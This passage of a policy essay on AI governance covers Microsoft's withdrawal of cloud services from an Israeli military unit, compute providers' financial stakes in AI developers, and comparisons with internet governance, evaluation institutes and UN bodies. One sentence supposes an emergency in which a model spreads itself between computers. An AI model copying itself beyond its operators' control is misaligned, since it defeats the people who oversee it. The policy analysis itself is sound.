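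Microsoft alone made the decision. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, told employees, "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company." He said reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents and messages but had not opened the customer's files. They found support for parts of the Guardian's story, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith also thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. The case supports the view that a provider can measure a customer's use but often needs someone else to explain its purpose.

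Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report of June 2026, states that the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. The ministry would have been responding to the company that had made the decision, and the report describes no independent appeal. It also describes no procedure for Palestinians who thought Microsoft should have acted earlier or gone further. Microsoft promised better checks before it signs national security contracts, and has given employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. In December 2025, its shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess its human rights checks (The National, 2026).

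The withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. Up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings appear to have left the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud (Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*). Campaigners quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained in place.

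Microsoft's decision also seems to have had an unintended effect. Israeli military officials said in 2025 that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. But in October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* described court filings in the case against a man accused of joining the 2023 Hamas attack. According to the filings, Israel's domestic security service had been unable to open the original recordings of his calls since the decision. The defendant asked the court to stop authenticating the copies, and no ruling has been reported. An independent appeal might have given the Israeli authorities a chance to ask for such evidence back.

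### Suppliers, investors and competitors

Frontier developers' main suppliers have invested in them and also build models of their own, whereas Microsoft neither owned any part of the Israeli ministry nor competed with it. The companies and their investors have disclosed the following stakes, though later funding rounds may have changed them.

| Provider | What it supplies | Disclosed investment | Its own models |
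|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing and chips | $8 billion in Anthropic by November 2024 | Nova |
| Google | Cloud computing and chips | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, worth about $135 billion; up to $5 billion agreed for Anthropic in November 2025 | MAI |
| Nvidia | Chips | Up to $10 billion agreed for Anthropic in November 2025 | Nemotron |

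Under the November 2025 deal, Anthropic also promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, whose data centres run largely on Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft suspended Anthropic for breaking a safety rule, it would lose sales and reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic, and Nvidia might lose sales too. The sums have since grown, and at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026, a 27 per cent stake in the company would be worth about $378 billion.

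The incentive reverses when the customer is mainly a competitor. A provider could hold back a rival without cutting it off, by delivering chips a few months late and blaming a shortage. Google divides its computing between its own AI researchers and its cloud customers, so a delay for a customer could benefit Gemini. Providers could also use the records they would keep for regulators to tell when a competitor was preparing a large new model.

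Heim and colleagues recognised these problems and suggested government inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, and rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers. They also mentioned a register of advanced chips, with compulsory reporting of sales and transfers, which would make it harder for a company to hide a data centre. Inspections matter most for Google and xAI, which train models on their own chips and so have no separate provider to check them.

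### Public rules or private judgement

Public authorities should set reporting thresholds and issue export licences. If every provider has to follow the same rule, a customer cannot escape it by moving from Microsoft to Amazon, and a provider has less room to favour a company it partly owns. Developers can also read the rule in advance and challenge it in court. A provider applying such a rule would be exercising authority delegated to it by a public body.

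The argument for private judgement is stronger when a government is the customer. In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) points out that courts often defer to security agencies, especially in wartime, and that agencies under pressure to prevent the next attack are poor judges of their own surveillance. A company that controls the servers may be the only outsider able to stop an abuse. A law that let providers act only on official orders would have required Microsoft to keep serving Unit 8200 unless a government objected. Officials can also misuse powers that providers hold on their behalf, for example by demanding customer records for intelligence work.

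But Berger also asks where such judgement should stop. If Microsoft may refuse to store intercepted calls, it is unclear whether it should also withdraw Word and Excel from the analysts who write about those calls. Other governments might respond by avoiding foreign cloud companies altogether. Microsoft's position has also changed. In 2017 it proposed that technology companies become a neutral "Digital Switzerland" in cyberattacks, but in 2022 it helped defend Ukraine's government networks. Many people would support both decisions, but a customer could not have predicted the second from the first.

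Providers should be able to refuse work that they reasonably believe is seriously abusive, but only under published terms, with written reasons and a quick appeal to somebody outside the company, and they should have to leave data intact during the appeal. For developers, the appeal would usually need to come before the cut-off. The Israeli ministry could reportedly plan a move to another cloud, but a start-up that lost 30,000 chips halfway through a training run might go bankrupt before anyone heard its case. When FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, an American court found that the review probably had to come first. In an emergency, such as a model spreading itself between computers, an exception could let the provider suspend service for a few days before the appeal.

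## How far the internet model fits AI, and rival plans for dividing authority

Cloud companies, developers, evaluators and standards committees each hold some authority over AI, but there is no agreement on how to divide it. Proposals often start from the internet because it is the best-known example of a global technology that engineers outside government help run. The comparison works fairly well for the protocols that connect AI systems, but much less well for decisions about how dangerous a model may be.

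### What the internet and AI have in common

AI agents increasingly depend on shared protocols, as computer networks do. MCP, like TCP/IP, became hard to avoid because so many others already used it. In both fields, most people who understand the technology work outside government. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review of three books on technology and power, cites a Stanford University count in which industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models of 2022. About 70 per cent of people who earn a PhD in AI now join companies, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago.

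These figures also point to a difference in who funded and employed the experts. The internet's early engineers worked outside government, but largely with public money, and no company owned TCP/IP. Modern AI also began in publicly funded universities, but then moved into companies. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Large companies came to employ many of the IETF's leading authors too, but only after the IETF had established its own procedures. In AI, a few rival companies employed most of the experts before anyone had agreed on procedures.

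Komaitis and Hickock (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, report a similar point from a workshop in Geneva. Participants said that the internet's multistakeholder model took decades to develop, while AI governance is taking shape during a rush of investment.

### Coordination and acceptable risk

The subject of the disputes matters more than their history. Internet bodies mostly solve coordination problems, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. People may argue about the choice, but once they have made it, nobody gains by ignoring it, which is why rival governments accept a single root zone. In AI safety, by contrast, a developer that spends six months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Voluntary cooperation is therefore much less stable, and somebody may have to check compliance and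 punish cheating.

Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, one of the books Chesterman reviews, praises ICANN as an example of patient international cooperation. Chesterman replies in a footnote that ICANN deals with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes" about unique identifiers. When two companies claim the same domain name, an arbitrator can look at who owns the trademark and who registered the name in bad faith. There is no comparable way to decide whether a small chance of an AI system helping a terrorist is too high.

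Chesterman is mostly right, although the sale of .org and Ukraine's requests raised broader questions. ICANN could answer Ukraine by declining to judge, but an AI safety body could not, because judging dangers would be its job. In the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the researcher Nanjira Sambuli observes that the multistakeholder model has often worked well for narrow technical standards. It ran into trouble when people applied it to ethics and rights, on which participants hold very different political views.

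Four of the five technical functions have a recognisable counterpart in AI.

| Function | AI counterpart | Main difference from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing protocols | The maintainers of MCP and other agent protocols | Contributors cannot remove MCP's leaders |
| Keeping registries | None yet | A developer needs no unique identifier to release a model |
| Operating infrastructure | Cloud companies | Several own shares in their largest AI customers |
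| Testing and certifying | METR, government institutes and auditors | Experts disagree about what a model should have to pass |
| Giving expert advice | The UN's scientific panel | Companies hold much of the evidence |

AI might still acquire a registry. If websites required every AI agent to prove whom it was acting for, whoever kept the list of valid identities could block an agent from those sites. For now, testing is the function that matters most for AI safety, and internet governance offers less guidance on testing than on names and protocols.

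### Linked evaluation institutes

Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, accepts much of this. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and does not want to copy the IETF or ICANN. He takes a more general lesson from them, that separate organisations can each do a limited job well if common procedures connect them.

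His main precedent comes from computer security. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was disorganised. The US government then paid for a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Governments, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and CERT did not become a world authority. In 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) began to connect the teams so they could share warnings and methods across borders.

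Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to develop in the same way. Few countries need a laboratory for frontier models, but a researcher in Nairobi may notice a model's problem with a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. With common methods, officials could compare results from London and Nairobi. The institutes would also need accreditation, secure ways to exchange sensitive findings, and controlled access to models. Governments would still make the rules, but no single company or government would control the knowledge used to make them.

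The response-team precedent fits AI institutes least well on access. A response team usually works for the organisation whose network it defends, so it can read the logs, disconnect a machine and install a fix. An AI institute examines another organisation's product and usually needs that organisation's permission, and without access, adding more institutes would not add much knowledge.

Komaitis can reply that his plan includes access, and that a network would be better able to demand it. A developer can ignore one small institute fairly easily, but refusing thirty at once would attract attention. That pressure would help, but a legal right to access would help more. The European Commission already has that right for general-purpose models, and it could share what it learned with other institutes if confidentiality rules allowed.

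A network also needs someone to decide who belongs. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended Huawei's team in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022. If an AI network excluded Chinese institutes on similar grounds, it would lose contact with the evaluators closest to many of the world's best open-weight models.

### A new international institution

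Komaitis was responding to a statement launched by Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026, the same text that appeared in the news a day later as a joint statement by 21 countries and the EU. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 21 leaders from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government published the call on 22 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, so one more had apparently joined. The list stayed open, and by 13 October Komaitis put the number at more than 30.

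The leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outside evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Komaitis supports the requests for testing and evaluation but has doubts about the institution.

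At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends in December, urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. The next day he argued to the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

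A good reason to want a single institution is that a model released in one country can cause harm in all the others, and a developer that dislikes one government's rules may be able to move to another country. But as of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an institution without those two countries could verify very little.

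Chesterman wrote in 2025 that there was "no appetite" for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He also thought AI was a poor match for nuclear energy, which depends on specific materials, because AI covers a wide range of techniques that are hard to contain. And UN bodies, which belong to states, are badly suited to dealing directly with companies.

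His political judgement now looks too sweeping, since more than 30 governments want at least to explore an institution, but it still seems right about Washington. The technical point is weaker for the largest models, because inspectors could count the chips needed to train them. Supporters could also begin with the least demanding part of the proposal, the power to call states together. American and Chinese officials might attend an emergency meeting without accepting anyone's standards. Britain may offer another route. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the country's presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

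### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments and other groups discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Panel gives every country the same evidence, and governments decide what to do about it.

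Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates in an open call. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

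Disclosure has not ended the argument about the independence of the Panel's members. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding. A rule against them would exclude many safety researchers, because a few donors fund much of the field. The Panel could instead publish each member's declaration and bar members from working on chapters that affect their funders.

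Advice can shape rules even when nobody has to follow it. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the definition of AI in the Panel's preliminary report leaves out the people who design and train models. He traces this trend through official definitions since 2019 and fears that lawmakers will copy the Panel's definition. He also quotes a passage on page 38 in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Its members had therefore not overlooked human responsibility, but a definition is easier to copy into a law than that passage is.

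A more basic weakness is that the Panel has no right to inspect models. Its members rely on research that others publish, and an annual report can miss several generations of models. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, offers a partial defence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He argues that such panels must balance scientists' freedom with governments' political needs, and that the climate and biodiversity panels show what they can achieve when they do. The Panel's lack of power may help it keep that balance, because governments have less reason to interfere with a body that cannot bind them. Countries that distrust American or Chinese evaluators may also accept its findings. However, the American vote shows that the government with the most influence over frontier developers objected even to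 a purely advisory body.

UN texts on AI use the term "technical community" loosely. In its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, the General Assembly invited "technical communities", among many other groups, to help develop rules "within their respective roles and responsibilities". It did not define them, and the 2025 review of the World Summit left them out of its paragraphs on AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) lists the technical community among those at the Geneva Dialogue, separately from technology companies, academia and civil society. That is a news agency's description, but it leaves hardly anyone in the technical community if engineers at Google count as part of a technology company, university researchers as academia and METR's staff as civil society.

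Some groups that sent proposals to the Dialogue counted technical experts as part of civil society, as Amandeep Gill had in 2023. In the September call, leaders avoided the problem by saying what companies and "qualified evaluators" should each do. This approach is better for AI because it makes people argue about who is qualified for a particular job instead of who belongs to a community.

### The argument from public representation

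Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to leaving the main decisions to any group of experts, executives or officials. Sam Altman had recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that any governance system should at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

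Suppose every evaluator agrees that a new model has one chance in 1,000 of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths. Experts are the right people to estimate that risk, but they have no special knowledge of whether others should accept it in return for faster medical research. They are even less able to decide for people in a country that would share the risk but get little of the benefit.

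Austin also criticises how the US government has used its power. The White House accord gives federal approval to regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards. The morning after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was already investigating several signatories. Officials can therefore choose which cooperation to permit and which to threaten, although no legislature has voted for either. In a poll Austin cites, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down.

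People outside the richest countries have even less say. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN report, for which he was the principal researcher, that examined some of the most prominent international AI initiatives. Seven wealthy countries belonged to all of them, and more than 100 countries belonged to none. In July 2026, over 45 organisations and experts asked the International Telecommunication Union for strong representation of civil society and academia on its new AI commission, according to ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

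Komaitis and Hickock argue that countries without computing power, research money or infrastructure can have little influence on AI governance even when they attend meetings. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Groups that wrote to the Dialogue asked for travel money, citizens' assemblies and translation beyond the UN's six languages.

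Deciding who may speak for the public is as hard as deciding who belongs to the technical community. Campaign groups appoint themselves. Sambuli notes that civil society's places usually go to large international organisations with offices in capital cities, and that many excluded countries would rather negotiate as governments. Polls reach more people, but respondents who say AI should slow down have not had to weigh the harms of delay.

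Britain's rules on embryo research, which Harding discusses, suggest an answer. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, and Parliament made the ban law in 1990. Scientists could explain how an embryo develops, but the limit was a moral and political choice. Chesterman cautions that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which made limits easier to draw. The division of work could still carry over to AI. Experts would estimate the dangers, a mixed committee or citizens' assembly would propose how much risk to accept, and a parliament would decide. This works within one country, but no parliament represents everyone a model could harm.

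### One central body or many

The choice between Komaitis's network and a new institution is an old one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) studied it in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, using the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements. They defined centralisation as the degree to which one global institution handles coordination, oversight or regulation. Most of the considerations they weighed can now be compared with events since.

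| Consideration | What Cihon and colleagues expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body would have more influence over states | Untested, because no such body exists |
| Cost of taking part | Many separate bodies would exclude poorer participants | Borne out |
| Speed | A central body would take a long time to create | Borne out, even for an advisory panel |
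| Breadth or depth | Strict rules would put off powerful states | Partly borne out |
| Forum shopping | Choosing among bodies could help or harm | Common, with unclear effects |
| Coordination | Separate bodies might organise themselves, or collide | Mixed |

In September 2024, UN members agreed to set up the scientific panel, which published its preliminary report 22 months later. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Guterres's one-year deadline is therefore very ambitious for anything binding.

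Cihon and colleagues expected that a central body would have to either restrict its membership or weaken its rules. The absence of the United States and China from the September call fits this expectation. But the United States voted against the Panel even though the Panel's powers were weak. The obstacle in that case was political, and Cihon and colleagues had also warned that a new institution might not resolve conflicts between powerful states.

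Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body suits you, or creating a new one. The leading developers are planning their own Standards Authority, Washington wrote its accord with companies, and Britain is looking to the G20. Some of these efforts may produce rules sooner than the UN could, but forum shopping also lets companies focus on the body that requires the least of them.

Cihon and colleagues were also right that decentralisation does not prevent capture. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but large companies can afford to send people to every smaller body, as they do with the national committees behind Europe's AI standards.

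Their most useful warning was that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better efforts for years. This favours starting with linked institutes and a small body that can convene states, and giving that body further powers only once it has members willing to accept them. This approach is also closer to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which governments wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

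This approach risks delay. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues recommended watching whether separate bodies would organise themselves, and six years later most evaluators still depend on developers' consent. Loose arrangements can grow into a strong institution, but the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade took 48 years to become the World Trade Organization.
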